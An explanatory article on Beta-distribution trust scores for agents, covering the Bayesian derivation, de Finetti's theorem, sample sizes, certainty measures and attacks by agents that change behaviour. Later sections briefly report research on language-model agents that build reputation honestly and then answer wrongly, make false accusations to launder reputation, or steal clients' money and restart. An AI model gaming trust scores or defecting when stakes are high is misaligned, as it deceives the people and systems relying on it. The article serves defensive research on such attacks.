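# Beta-distribution trust scores for agents, and what happens when the agents change

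## How agreements and disagreements become a trust score

A trust score estimates how likely a source's next statement is to agree with other evidence. Computer systems use these scores when they depend on many sources that they do not control, such as sellers in an online market, peers in a file-sharing network, or cars on a road. A popular method is to count how many of a source's statements agree with the other evidence and how many disagree. The score is close to the share that agree. The Beta distribution, a family of curves from probability theory, gives the exact formula and a measure of how much evidence supports the score. The formula assumes that a source is equally reliable on every occasion, but many sources are not, and some change on purpose. Much of the later work on the method therefore tries to account for these changes in reliability.

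Researchers use the terms trust, trustworthiness and reputation loosely. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) defines trust as one party's subjective belief about what another will do, trustworthiness as the objective quality that justifies that belief, and reputation as a community's view, formed from pooled ratings and reviews. The Beta method treats trustworthiness as an unknown probability and trust as a distribution over the possible values of that probability.

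### Four observers at an intersection

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a busy intersection where three sensors on poles also watch the traffic. Each of the four scans the scene with lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and sends a list of the objects it finds to a central computer. The computer puts the lists on one map, works out which entries refer to the same object, and merges them, so the car can learn about a pedestrian behind a parked van. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, simulated intersections like this one to test their "multi-agent trust estimator". They assume the attacker is an insider who controls one of the four observers and holds valid cryptographic keys, so encryption and identity checks don't help. The insider can add objects that do not exist, delete objects that do, or shift them.

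The central computer can't see the street, so it can only compare the observers' lists of objects. For each object on the merged map, it checks whether a given observer should have seen it. If so, listing the object counts as an agreement, and leaving it out counts as a disagreement. If an observer lists an object where the others have a clear view and find nothing, that also counts against the observer.

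A missed object counts against a sensor only if the sensor should have seen it, so failing to report a cyclist hidden behind a bus is no evidence against the sensor. Earlier systems often assumed a fixed circular field of view, which would penalise the sensor anyway. Hallyburton and Pajic instead estimate the visible area in each frame from the points where the laser beams stop.

An *agent* is anything that sends statements the system relies on, in this case the car and each sensor. The *reference* is the evidence the system uses to check an agent's statement, usually the statements of the other agents. A *consistency report* is the yes-or-no record of one such check. The *trust score* is the probability, given the reports so far, that the agent's next report will be consistent. The *cut-off* is the score below which the system flags or ignores the agent.

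These terms measure agreement rather than truth, so the score is only as reliable as the reference. An honest agent among liars, for example, would be scored as inconsistent. The terms also don't measure motive, so a sensor with a cracked lens can end up with the same score as one under an attacker's control. Hallyburton and Pajic accept this because they use "trust" to mean a mixture of competence and integrity.

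### The Beta distribution

Let θ stand for the probability that a given agent's report is consistent. Nobody knows θ, so the method describes what the system believes about it with a curve over the interval from 0 to 1, high over the plausible values and low over the implausible ones. The Beta density is

p(θ) = θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where α and β are positive numbers and B(α, β) is the integral of the numerator from 0 to 1, which makes the total area under the curve equal to 1. With α = β = 1 both exponents are zero and the curve is flat, so every value of θ is equally plausible. A larger α moves the curve to the right, towards reliability, and a larger β moves it to the left. Raising both in proportion makes it narrower. The mean and variance are

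mean = α / (α+β)

variance = αβ / [(α+β)² (α+β+1)]

The trust score is the mean of the beta distribution, α/(α+β). If θ were known, it would be the probability that the next report is consistent. Because θ is unknown, that probability is the average of θ over the distribution, which is the mean. If the mean is m, the variance is m(1−m)/(α+β+1), so for a given score the spread depends only on α+β.

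### What one report does

The distribution that the system holds before any report arrives is the prior. Suppose the prior is Beta(α, β) and the agent then collects s consistent and f inconsistent reports. If the reports are independent of one another for a given θ, the probability of that particular run is a product, with one factor θ for each consistent report and one factor 1−θ for each inconsistent one:

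θ^s · (1−θ)^f

By Bayes' theorem the new density is proportional to the prior density times this product. The constant B(α, β) does not involve θ, so it can wait. Multiplying the rest means adding exponents:

θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1) · θ^s · (1−θ)^f = θ^(α+s−1) · (1−θ)^(β+f−1)

The right-hand side is the numerator of a Beta density, with α+s in place of α and β+f in place of β. Only one scaling constant makes the area under it 1, so the new distribution is Beta(α+s, β+f), and the new trust score is (α+s)/(α+β+s+f).

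Statisticians call a prior that keeps its form in this way conjugate. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) notes that the general problem of tracking an agent's reliability from a stream of data has an exact solution in only a few special cases. In other cases a system has to approximate, for instance with many weighted random samples. With the beta prior, the system just stores two numbers per agent and adds to them. When reports have more than two possible outcomes, the same argument works with the Dirichlet distribution, which has one count for each outcome.

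If the current score is m and α+β = N, one consistent report raises the score by (1−m)/(N+1), and one inconsistent report lowers it by m/(N+1). Both changes shrink as N grows.

The counts don't have to be whole numbers. In Hallyburton and Pajic's system, each check produces a value v and a confidence c, both between 0 and 1, and adds c·v to α and c·(1−v) to β. A "yes" (v = 1) with full confidence adds 1 to α, as in the plain method, and a "yes" with confidence 0.5 adds 0.5.

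For sensors, independence looks like the most doubtful step in the derivation. The simulated sensors at the intersection record ten frames a second. A sensor that mistakes a mailbox for a child in one frame will probably do so in the next, so the 200 frames in twenty seconds provide far fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence. If the system counts each frame as a report, the score may still be about right, but the variance will be too small. Counting one report per encounter with an object would be safer, but learning would be slower.

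### The running example

All later examples use the flat prior Beta(1,1) and a cut-off of 0.8. Suppose a newly installed roadside sensor produces three consistent reports, then an inconsistent one, then four more consistent ones.

| Report | Distribution | Trust score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | Beta(1,1) | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| consistent | Beta(2,1) | 0.667 | 0.236 |
| consistent | Beta(3,1) | 0.750 | 0.194 |
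| consistent | Beta(4,1) | 0.800 | 0.163 |
| inconsistent | Beta(4,2) | 0.667 | 0.178 |
| consistent | Beta(5,2) | 0.714 | 0.160 |
| consistent | Beta(6,2) | 0.750 | 0.144 |
| consistent | Beta(7,2) | 0.778 | 0.131 |
| consistent | Beta(8,2) | 0.800 | 0.121 |

The first report moves the score by 0.167 and the last by 0.022. The standard deviation mostly falls, but it rises at the fourth report because a surprising observation can increase uncertainty about θ.

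Three consistent reports take the sensor to the cut-off, and after one inconsistent report it needs four more to get back. This exchange rate is general. The condition for passing, (1+s)/(2+s+f) ≥ 0.8, rearranges to

s ≥ 3 + 4f

so every inconsistent report costs four consistent ones, whenever it occurs.

A newcomer starts at 0.5, which is below the cut-off, so the system has to keep checking agents that it does not yet rely on. Otherwise no newcomer could get its first three reports. Hallyburton and Pajic have a similar rule for objects: the central computer flags a distrusted object but keeps it in memory, so that it can keep updating the agents' scores. They also point out that the prior can reflect what is already known about an agent. An operator who has inspected a sensor could start it at, say, Beta(40,2), and a few such sensors could outweigh a larger number of unknown ones.

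Any cut-off will sometimes flag an honest agent, which is called a *false alarm*. Suppose the cut-off is 0.8 and an honest sensor's reports are consistent 90% of the time. After 20 reports, its score is below the cut-off if four or more were inconsistent, which has about a 13% chance of happening. After 100 reports, twenty or more must be inconsistent, and the chance is about 0.2%.

### Equal scores, unequal certainty

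The score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with 1 consistent report out of 2 gets Beta(2,2), and an agent with 100 out of 200 gets Beta(101,101), but both score 0.5. Beta(2,2) has a standard deviation of 0.22, and its middle 95% runs from 0.09 to 0.91. Beta(101,101) has a standard deviation of 0.035, and its middle 95% runs from 0.43 to 0.57. Both agents fall below a cut-off of 0.8, although the one with two reports still has about a 10% chance of being more than 80% reliable, while the other has practically no chance.

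Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005) deal with this in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* by keeping a second number. Their model, TRAVOS, defines confidence as the probability that θ lies within a chosen distance of the score. With a distance of 0.1, the agent with two reports gets a confidence of 0.30 and the agent with 200 gets more than 0.99. When confidence is below a set minimum, an agent in TRAVOS asks other agents for their counts and adds them to its own. Wang and Singh (2007) also derive a measure of certainty from the whole distribution of the probability instead of its mean alone.

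The difference matters in practice near the cut-off. The new sensor in the running example passes after three consistent reports, but under Beta(4,1) there is still a 41% chance that its θ is below 0.8. If that risk is too high, the system should require a minimum number of reports as well as a minimum score.

### From marketplaces to vehicles

The method took its best-known form in a paper about online trade. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, wanted a substitute for contract enforcement between strangers on the internet, where it is often unclear whose law applies and where a lawsuit can cost more than the goods. After each sale the buyer and the seller rate each other, a central office adds up the ratings, and everyone can look up the result before the next deal. Their worked example has seven good outcomes and one bad, which gives Beta(8,2) and a score of 0.8,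 the last row of the table above. (They call 0.8 the most likely value, which is a little loose. The curve peaks at 0.875, and 0.8 is its mean.)

The 2002 paper already contains much of what later authors built on. In its system, a rating can be partly good and partly bad, can carry more weight when the sale was large, and counts for less when the rater has a poor reputation. A forgetting factor reduces the weight of old ratings. The authors mainly argued that their system rested on statistics, while most of its rivals were "intuitive and ad hoc". Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt (2002) made much the same complaint about earlier scoring formulas in *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation*. They defined trust as an expectation about another agent's future behaviour, based on the history of encounters with it.

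Other fields soon adopted the idea. In 2004 Sonja Buchegger and Jean-Yves Le Boudec published a reputation system for peer-to-peer networks and mobile ad hoc networks, in which devices pass on each other's messages without fixed base stations. TRAVOS followed in 2005 for software agents that belong to different organisations and have to choose partners. Each agent keeps its own counts, with no central office. Teacy and colleagues state that borrowed counts are as good as first-hand ones only if the agent under assessment treats all its partners alike and those who pass on counts do so truthfully. They expected both conditions to fail often, and much of their paper is about discounting raters whose past opinions proved inaccurate.

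*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) lists half a dozen systems built on the Beta model or its extensions, with uses in auctions, file sharing, message routing and online games. Liu adds wireless sensor networks to the fields that need trust models, and vehicle networks are a more recent case. What a report means depends on the setting. A buyer's rating records whether a person was satisfied, while a consistency report at the intersection records whether two lists match, and a machine can produce thousands of those in an hour.

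### One probability for all time

The derivation gave θ no time index. ElSalamouny and colleagues explain that each agent therefore has one fixed number between 0 and 1, and every interaction succeeds with that probability, whenever it takes place. Liu writes this as θ_k = θ_(k−1), meaning that reliability at this step equals reliability at the step before. This is the *fixed-trust assumption*. It has a serious defence, but it also has critics. Hallyburton and Pajic fault an earlier Beta method for multi-agent systems for requiring trust to stay fixed when an attack can begin at any time. Wang, Zeng and Liu (2007) proposed that method in *An Autonomous Trust Construction System Based on Bayesian Method*.

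Because of this assumption, the score doesn't depend on the order of the reports. In the plain method, or *full count*, every past report keeps its full weight, and only the totals s and f enter the formula. The agent with 100 consistent reports out of 200 may have been erratic all along, or it may have been perfect for the first 100 reports and wrong in every one since. The full count gives Beta(101,101), with a small standard deviation, in both cases, although the sensible forecast for the next report is about 0.5 in the first case and close to zero in the second.

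An agent can change like this without being hostile. ElSalamouny and colleagues give the example of one that switches between a normal mode and a "do-not-disturb" mode. But a hostile agent can change deliberately. In an *on-off attack*, it alternates between good and bad behaviour so that its trust score stays acceptable. Jøsang and Ismail knew of a similar but cruder scheme on eBay, where three men had tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and by making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious, and the sale collapsed just before completion.

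## The case for treating trust as fixed

There is a serious argument for using the full count, even though the possibility that agents change is a reason to doubt it. The argument starts from what the observer knows about the order of the reports, and it doesn't require every agent to have a constant, built-in reliability.

### When the order carries no information

Suppose a sensor has produced two consistent reports and one inconsistent one. The inconsistent report could have come first, second or third. An observer who gives these three orders the same probability, and does the same for all possible orders of any longer run with given totals, treats the reports as *exchangeable*. The plain Beta method treats them this way. With the flat prior, two consistent reports followed by an inconsistent one have probability 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/12, and so does each of the other two orders.

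An observer can treat reports as exchangeable without treating them as independent. In this example, two consistent reports raise the observer's probability that the next report will be consistent from 1/2 to 3/4.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that exchangeability leads back to a single unknown probability. Take a sequence of yes-or-no reports that is exchangeable and could continue indefinitely. Its probabilities are exactly those of a two-step process, in which chance first picks one value of θ from some distribution F and then generates every report independently with that θ:

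P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^s · (1−θ)^f dF(θ)

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and s and f are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent reports among the n. θ is the long-run share of consistent reports, and F is the observer's prior for that share. An observer who sees no information in the order of the reports therefore has to reason as if the agent had one unknown probability of giving a consistent report, whether or not anything inside the agent corresponds to it. The theorem doesn't require F to be a Beta distribution, so using one is a further choice, which matters less as reports accumulate.

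The right-hand side contains only the totals. Whatever θ is, all orders with the same totals are equally likely, so learning the order can't change anyone's beliefs about θ. Statisticians call such totals *sufficient*. A system that stores two counts per agent and discards the sequence therefore loses no information about θ.

The condition that the sequence could continue matters for very short runs. If an agent must fail exactly once in two reports, and both orders are equally likely, its reports are exchangeable. But no mixture of fixed probabilities can allow one success while ruling out two. For a short stretch of a long exchangeable sequence, such a mixture is a close approximation.

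Exchangeability is safest to assume when the sampling method guarantees it. If an auditor picks reports at random from a sensor's log for the past month, the order of the picks doesn't matter, even if the sensor broke down halfway through. The count then estimates the sensor's average reliability over the month. The assumption is much less safe when reports arrive in the order the agent made them and are used to predict what the agent will do next.

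An observer who has kept the order of the reports can test the assumption of exchangeability. If 4 of 20 reports are inconsistent, there are 4,845 possible orders, all equally likely under the assumption. The 4 inconsistent reports come last in only one of those orders, so an observer who sees that order has good reason to suspect a change. A system that keeps only the counts can't run this test.

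### How many reports are enough

If θ is fixed, the score converges to it. With the flat prior, the expected score after n reports is (1+nθ)/(n+2), which differs from θ by (1−2θ)/(n+2). The variance of the score over repeated histories is nθ(1−θ)/(n+2)², which is close to θ(1−θ)/n when n is large. The variance of the Beta distribution itself, m(1−m)/(n+3) for a score of m, shrinks at the same rate, so its spread is a reasonable estimate of the actual error. The standard deviation falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving the error takes about four times as many reports.

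Suppose an operator wants to estimate a reliability of 0.9 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. When the number of reports n is large, the score is roughly normal, so it lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. Setting 1.96 · √(0.9 · 0.1/n) equal to 0.05 gives n = 138.3, so the operator needs about 139 reports.

Mui and colleagues give a more cautious rule that holds for every θ and doesn't use the normal approximation. It comes from the Chernoff bound, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. For an error of ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of encounters must be at least

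m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

which is 738 for the same target.

| Largest error, with 95% confidence | Reports needed if θ is 0.9 | Reports needed for any θ, by the Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 35 | 185 |
| 0.05 | 139 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 3,458 | 18,445 |

Mui and colleagues also use this threshold, m, to weight second-hand evidence. If two agents have had fewer than m encounters, the link between them gets a weight equal to the number of encounters divided by m. With a threshold of 738, a link with 74 encounters gets a weight of about 0.1.

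For a stable agent, keeping every report gives a more precise estimate than discarding old ones. If a system used only the latest 20 reports, the standard deviation for this agent would stay at about 0.067, however long the system watched. With every report counted, it falls to 0.013 after 500 reports. ElSalamouny and colleagues formalised this loss of precision for very stable agents.

Part of this argument holds even if reliability varies. If the reports are independent but each has its own probability of being consistent, the score still approaches the average of those probabilities, and does so slightly more precisely than the formula for a fixed θ implies. The full count is therefore still a good estimate of an agent's average past behaviour, though it can be badly wrong about the next report. That average may be what a buyer wants to know before signing a year's contract with a supplier.

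### Certainty and conflicting evidence

The full count also supports measures of how much the observer knows. The confidence measure in TRAVOS depends on a chosen distance from the score, such as 0.1. Wang and Singh (2010), in *Evidence-Based Trust*, define a measure that needs no such choice. They compare the density f(θ) with the flat density, which equals 1 everywhere and represents complete ignorance:

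c = ½ ∫ |f(θ) − 1| dθ

The density must lose as much area below 1 as it gains above 1, so the factor of one half avoids counting the same shift twice. Certainty c therefore runs from 0 to 1. One consistent report changes the flat density to 2θ. The area above 1 is then 1/4, all of it over the upper half of the interval, so the certainty is 0.25.

Wang and Singh motivate the definition with a bin of black and white balls. Suppose the bin holds ten balls, and we know only that at least three are white and at least four are black. The share of white balls then lies between 0.3 and 0.6. With a flat density over that range, the formula gives a certainty of 0.7, the fraction of balls whose colour is known.

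They prove that certainty rises with the amount of evidence if the share of good reports stays the same. They also prove that for a fixed number of reports it is lowest when the evidence is evenly split. Four reports that all agree give 0.54, three against one give 0.35, and two against two give 0.29. An earlier measure by Audun Jøsang depends only on the number of reports and gives 0.80 in all three cases. With an even split, ten reports give a certainty of 0.45 and a hundred give 0.76. (Wang and Singh print 0.46 and 0.70 for these two cases, but their formula gives the values here.)

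New evidence can also lower certainty. Ten inconsistent reports give a certainty of 0.72, and ten consistent ones after that lower it to 0.56. This makes sense if θ is fixed, because the second batch points to a different θ than the first. But the measure ignores order, just as the score does, so twenty reports that alternated between consistent and inconsistent would also end at 0.56. The agent in the earlier example, which is perfect for 100 reports and wrong for the next 100, gets a certainty of 0.82.

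The measure helps combine evidence from several people. Wang and Singh split certainty into belief and disbelief, in proportion to the good and bad experiences, and call the remainder uncertainty. Eight good experiences and two bad ones give 0.42 belief, 0.10 disbelief and 0.48 uncertainty. Each triple corresponds to exactly one pair of counts, so a system can convert in either direction. In their example, Jon hears about these ten experiences from Alice, whom he trusts at 0.2. He multiplies her belief and disbelief by 0.2 and converts the result back into counts, which gives 0.43 good experiences and 0.11 bad ones. He can then add these to evidence from others.

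They tested the approach on the ratings of five Amazon sellers of the *Slumdog Millionaire* soundtrack, predicting each rating from the earlier ones. Their method had a smaller average error than a running average for all five sellers, such as 0.388 against 0.473 for one and 0.122 against 0.135 for another. They also joined the ratings of different sellers into one record, to imitate a seller who changes partway through, and their method still did best. But all the sellers had high ratings, as they point out, so the change was mild and the test is weak evidence about agents that turn hostile.

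### Distance from an agent's true behaviour

Krukow, Nielsen and Sassone, in *Probabilistic Computational Trust*, and the same three researchers in *Towards a Formal Framework for Computational Trust* (2007), wanted to compare scoring methods by mathematics instead of simulation. They treat a method as a rule that turns a history of reports into a probability for the next one. For yes-or-no reports, they measure the distance from the true θ to a score m with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory:

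D = θ log₂(θ/m) + (1−θ) log₂((1−θ)/(1−m))

D is measured in bits and is zero only when m equals θ. If θ is 0.9, a score of 0.8 has a distance of 0.05 bits and a score of 0.5 has a distance of 0.53 bits. A method may do well on one history and badly on another, so they average D over all histories of length n, weighting each by its probability under an assumed model of the agent.

They used this to compare two methods that both assume a fixed θ. One is the score of Mui and colleagues, (s+1)/(n+2), which is the full count with a flat prior. The other is a maximum-likelihood method by Zoran Despotovic and Karl Aberer, which in this setting reduces to the plain share s/n. If θ is exactly 0 or 1, the plain share is right from the first report and the Beta score is slightly off. For any other θ, the plain share has an infinite average distance. For example, an agent with θ = 0.9 has a 73% chance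 of starting with three reports of success, which would put the plain share's probability of failure at zero. The divergence is then infinite, because a failure can still happen.

This result depends on the error measure. By mean squared error, the plain share would do better after three reports from this agent, with 0.030 against 0.036. The divergence is the better measure if treating a possible failure as impossible would be disastrous.

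Krukow and colleagues then consider a whole family of scores, (s+ε)/(n+2ε), which correspond to the priors Beta(ε, ε). Unless θ is exactly 1/2, one value of ε is best for every length of history:

ε = 2θ(1−θ) / (2θ−1)²

For θ = 0.9, the best ε is 0.28. The flat prior, with ε = 1, is best only when θ is about 0.79 or 0.21. An operator can't calculate the best ε without knowing θ, so choosing a prior means guessing where θ lies.

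Sassone and colleagues suggest judging a method by whether its average distance from the truth tends to zero as the history grows. The full count meets this standard if θ is fixed and lies strictly between 0 and 1, since its average distance after n reports is then roughly 0.72/n bits, or about 0.004 after 200 reports. The full count can fail the standard if the agent changes. If the earlier agent, with 100 consistent reports followed by 100 inconsistent ones, has a 5% chance of being consistent in its next report, its score of 0.5 is 0.71 bits from the truth, nearly 200 times as far as in the fixed case.

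The framework doesn't depend on fixed trust, because the model of the agent is an input. Sassone and colleagues accept that a single fixed probability may be unrealistic in several applications and want to extend their work to agents that change. But they criticize systems that add a forgetting factor to the Beta method without explaining mathematically what the bias towards recent reports achieves.

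### The objection from sudden attacks

In December 2006, at a conference in Hong Kong, Wang and colleagues presented a trust system for large, open systems in which no user can know how reliable every source is. It gives each agent a trust value by a Bayesian method, then uses graph theory to combine values and search for paths of trust between agents. They reported that it was effective in simulations. *Trust based cooperative system formation and evolution*, a companion paper, also scores agents by a Bayesian method and updates the trust connections between them. This lets the network change, but it is different from allowing for a change in an agent's underlying reliability.

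Hallyburton and Pajic describe the 2006 system as estimating Beta distributions from binary inputs, and they object that it requires fixed trust. In their case studies, the attacks begin two seconds into the scene, so a sensor's true reliability drops partway through the record. An observer who expects such attacks can't treat all orders of successes and failures as equally likely, because an attack would produce a run of failures at the end. De Finetti's theorem then no longer justifies using the full count.

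Hallyburton and Pajic also fault the 2006 system for failing to handle natural errors in perception. That is a weak objection to Beta scores in general, since any θ below 1 allows for some errors. Their objection about time is much stronger, though it doesn't count against the Beta distribution itself, which they keep in their own system. They acknowledge that without fixed trust they can't formally prove that their estimates converge, because attacks can begin at any time. They rely instead on experiments, in which the estimates converged over short periods.

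How much the objection matters depends on what the fixed-trust assumption means. If it means that each agent's reliability never changes, the objection refutes it. A single compromised sensor is a counterexample, and a system built to resist insiders has to expect one.

Wang and Singh defend treating trust as fixed only as a working approximation over a limited period. They consider agents of "(more or less) fixed types", such as an airline whose service depends on its aircraft, lounges and staff training. The airline can get better or worse, but only slowly, so it makes sense for a passenger to treat it as stable. Incentives may lead agents to change their behaviour, but over a longer time than a single encounter.

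The sample sizes above help to judge this approximation. If a roadside sensor meets a new object every five seconds and the system counts one report per object, collecting 139 reports takes just under 12 minutes. If the sensor's reliability drifts by at most 0.02 in that time, the drift adds at most 0.02 to the error. Dust slowly building up on the lens would probably stay within this limit, but an attacker taking over the sensor in the sixth minute would not. The objection therefore applies when changes can be sudden. It also applies when a system never starts a new count, because counting for a year means assuming that reliability is stable for a year.

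Other researchers adopt the assumption mainly for convenience. Mui and colleagues admit in a footnote that it is unrealistic to treat repeated dealings between two agents as independent trials with one probability, and they say they are working on refinements. The counts still summarize the past with little computation, but 738 encounters guarantee an error below 0.05, with 95% confidence, only if the assumption holds. If it doesn't, only tests on agents that change can show how well the score predicts what they will do next.

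## How an attacker who changes behaviour exploits a full count

An agent can exploit a full count in two ways. It can build up a long record of good reports and then misbehave until its score falls below the cut-off, which depends on the score reacting slowly. Or it can misbehave once, behave well until its score recovers, and repeat this indefinitely, even with a short record.

### How long a good record protects an agent

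Suppose a roadside sensor has produced 98 consistent reports and no inconsistent ones. Its distribution is Beta(99,1) and its score is 0.99. Then an attacker takes over the sensor, and every later report is inconsistent. After k of these the score is 99/(100+k), which is below 0.8 when

100 + k > 99/0.8 = 123.75

The sensor therefore still passes after 23 bad reports in a row, with a score of 0.805, and fails at the 24th, with 0.798.

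If the sensor has s consistent reports on record instead of 98, it fails once the number of bad reports exceeds (s+1)/4 − 1. A sensor with a perfect record can therefore send about a quarter as many bad reports as it has good ones before it fails. The fraction is a ninth with a cut-off of 0.9 and a nineteenth with a cut-off of 0.95.

| Consistent reports on record | Score | Bad reports needed to fall below 0.8 | Below 0.9 | Below 0.95 |
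|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.95 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 98 | 0.99 | 24 | 11 | 5 |
| 998 | 0.999 | 249 | 111 | 52 |
| 9,998 | 0.9999 | 2,499 | 1,111 | 526 |

If the sensor encounters a new object every five seconds, it accumulates 17,280 reports in a day. After one perfect day, an attacker could falsify every report for six hours before the score fell below 0.8. After a perfect year, the attacker could do so for three months. Ordinary errors shorten these periods, so if the sensor was right only 90% of the time on the first day, the attacker would have about three hours.

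Wu and Konstantinidis describe reputation as building up slowly, though bad events can damage it quickly. Once the record is long, a full count changes slowly in both directions. Under Beta(99,1), the probability that the next three reports are all inconsistent is 1/100 · 2/101 · 3/102, or about 1 in 172,000. Yet three such reports only lower the score from 0.99 to 0.96, because the full count ignores the order of the reports.

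Even a fast score would be too slow to stop some attacks. *MiniRep* (2026) deals with language models that debate a question and combine their answers, giving more weight to agents with better reputations. A capable malicious agent can answer honestly until its reputation is high and then submit a wrong answer to a later task. In one example, three such agents give one answer and the other seven give another. The three win if each has more than 7/3 times the weight of each of the seven. Their reputations can be lowered only after the group has given the wrong answer.

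### The con-man attack

Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, studied the second way of exploiting a score. They define an attack as a sequence of good and bad acts that a malicious agent uses to gain or keep a trustworthy status. A trust model is vulnerable to the attack if an agent that knows all or part of the model can keep that status. They distinguish three levels of risk:

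- Low: the attack works only for some settings of the model, and the attacker has to know them.
- Medium: the attack works for all settings, but the attacker still has to know them.
- High: the attack works under any conditions, even if the attacker doesn't know the settings.

In the con-man attack, the attacker picks a target score Tc, behaves well until its score reaches Tc, defects once, and starts again. The question is how many good reports it needs after each defection. Let N stand for α+β, and suppose the score is exactly Tc, so that α = Tc·N. The defection adds 1 to β, and g good reports then add g to α. The score is back at its target when

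(Tc·N + g) / (N + 1 + g) = Tc

Multiplying out gives Tc·N + g = Tc·N + Tc + Tc·g. The terms with N cancel, which leaves

g = Tc / (1 − Tc)

This is 4 for a target of 0.8 (the exchange rate from the running example), 9 for 0.9 and 19 for 0.95.

The length of an agent's record doesn't change how many good reports it needs to recover from a defection. One defection lowers the score of an agent with Beta(8,2) from 0.8 to 0.727, and that of an agent with Beta(800,200) only to 0.799. But each good report also raises the second agent's score by much less, so both need four good reports to return to the target of 0.8. The prior doesn't change this number either, since it only affects how long the agent takes to reach the target for the first time.

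Salehi-Abari and White (2010) give the full proof in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*. They assume, as above, that the score is exactly Tc before each defection, and note in a footnote that this simplification needs more investigation. It is harmless for Beta scores, because an agent whose score is above Tc when it defects needs fewer good reports to get back to Tc. Tc/(1−Tc) good reports, rounded up, are therefore always enough.

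Salehi-Abari and White conclude that Beta models are vulnerable at the high level, because the attacker can calculate g from a target it chose itself. This slightly overstates the attacker's power, because a target is only useful if it is at least as high as the system's cut-off, and an attacker that doesn't know the cut-off may aim too low. It can allow for this by aiming at 0.95, but then it can defect only once in twenty reports instead of once in five. They prove similar results for three other models, two of which give recent reports more weight. They also propose a rule called AER, under which each defection takes more good reports to repair than the last.

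The simulations of the Beta model had one con-man and one victim, and used targets of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The formula gives 2.33, 4, 9 and 19 good reports for these targets, and the con-man regained its target in every cycle. This result confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about harm, because the trust score had no effect on the victim's behaviour. The victim played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the con-man's last move.

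A recent system for language models has the same weakness. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that compete, for example by marketing products on social media, and can report competitors for breaking the rules. One of their mechanisms scores each agent by how many of its accusations prove valid, starting from Beta(2,1) and a score of 2/3. An agent that makes two valid accusations for every false one never falls below its starting score. If it instead makes one valid accusation for every two false ones, its score approaches 1/3, so its accusations keep some weight. Ye and Steinhardt call this "reputation laundering" and propose escalating penalties.

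The paper derives the laundering problem from the formula, but its simulations did show agents making false accusations. In two of the three environments, a much larger share of accusations were false when they came from language models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code than when they came from models fine-tuned on good data. The bad advice and insecure code had nothing to do with the simulated markets, and nobody had trained or told these models to misuse the reporting system.

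### An agent that really is 80% reliable

An agent that defects once in every five reports is consistent 80% of the time, so a score of 0.8 is correct on average. A sensor that makes random mistakes at the same rate would get the same score, and an operator who sets the cut-off at 0.8 accepts such a sensor. Under Salehi-Abari and White's definition, a system is vulnerable if a malicious agent can keep a trustworthy status, regardless of the losses it causes. Any system that tolerates some errors will allow an agent to make that many errors on purpose.

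Raising the cut-off reduces this allowance, but the cut-off has to stay below the accuracy of honest agents. If honest sensors are right 90% of the time, a cut-off of 0.95 would eventually flag nearly all of them. With a cut-off of 0.8, an attacker whose sensor has the same natural error rate can falsify about one in nine of its correct reports and still be right 80% of the time.

The con-man does more harm than a random sensor with the same score because it chooses when to defect. Suppose the system relies on an agent only when its score is at least 0.8, but keeps checking it at other times. A con-man with Beta(8,2) then goes through this cycle:

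| Score before the report | Does the system rely on the agent? | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | yes | inconsistent |
| 0.727 | no | consistent |
| 0.750 | no | consistent |
| 0.769 | no | consistent |
| 0.786 | no | consistent |
| 0.800 | yes | inconsistent |

Four in five of the attacker's reports are consistent, so the score is accurate on average, but it is wrong every time the system relies on a report, because those reports are all inconsistent.

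This version of the attack works only if an agent can repair its score while the system ignores its reports. In a market where buyers avoid sellers below the cut-off, a seller that fell below it would have no sales to help it recover. It would have to build up four extra good reports before each defection to keep its score from falling below 0.8. Buyers would then lose one sale in five, as the score implies, unless the seller also chose which sale to cheat on.

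### Cheating when the stakes are high

Suppose a seller makes four sales of $10 and one of $500. It delivers the four cheap items but takes the $500 without delivering anything. If it repeats this, its score stays near 0.8, although it delivers only $40 worth of goods for every $540 it receives. This costs its buyers $500 per five sales, compared with an average of $108 if the seller cheated on one sale in five at random.

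A higher cut-off slows the attack but leaves it profitable. If a quarter of the selling price is profit, the seller would earn $135 by trading honestly on these five sales and $510 by cheating on the large one. With a cut-off of 0.95, it needs nineteen small sales for each large one, and would earn $172.50 per cycle by trading honestly and $547.50 by cheating. The small sales are also profitable, so the seller loses only time while rebuilding its score.

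A compromised sensor at the intersection could likewise report parked cars correctly all day but leave one pedestrian out of its reports. The full count would treat that omission as one inconsistent report among many.

One remedy is to weight each report by what was at stake, which Jøsang and Ismail allowed for in 2002. If every dollar counts as one unit of evidence and the cut-off is 0.8, an agent that cheats on a $500 sale needs $2,000 of honest sales, or 200 sales of $10, to repair its score. This is easy when sales have prices. For a sensor, somebody would have to decide in advance how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian than a parked car.

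*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which AI agents handle other people's money and can easily abandon an identity. An agent with a higher rating and a longer record attracts more business, which gives it more future income to lose but also lets it steal more at once.

In their model, an honest agent earns a fee on the money it handles, and a dishonest one steals a fraction of that money and then pays to start again. Suppose the fee is 5% a month, the agent could steal 50%, and restarting costs $1,000. Ignoring the cost of good service, theft brings in more than that month's honest work once the agent handles more than about $2,200 (1,000/0.45). An agent with a poor reputation may never handle that much.

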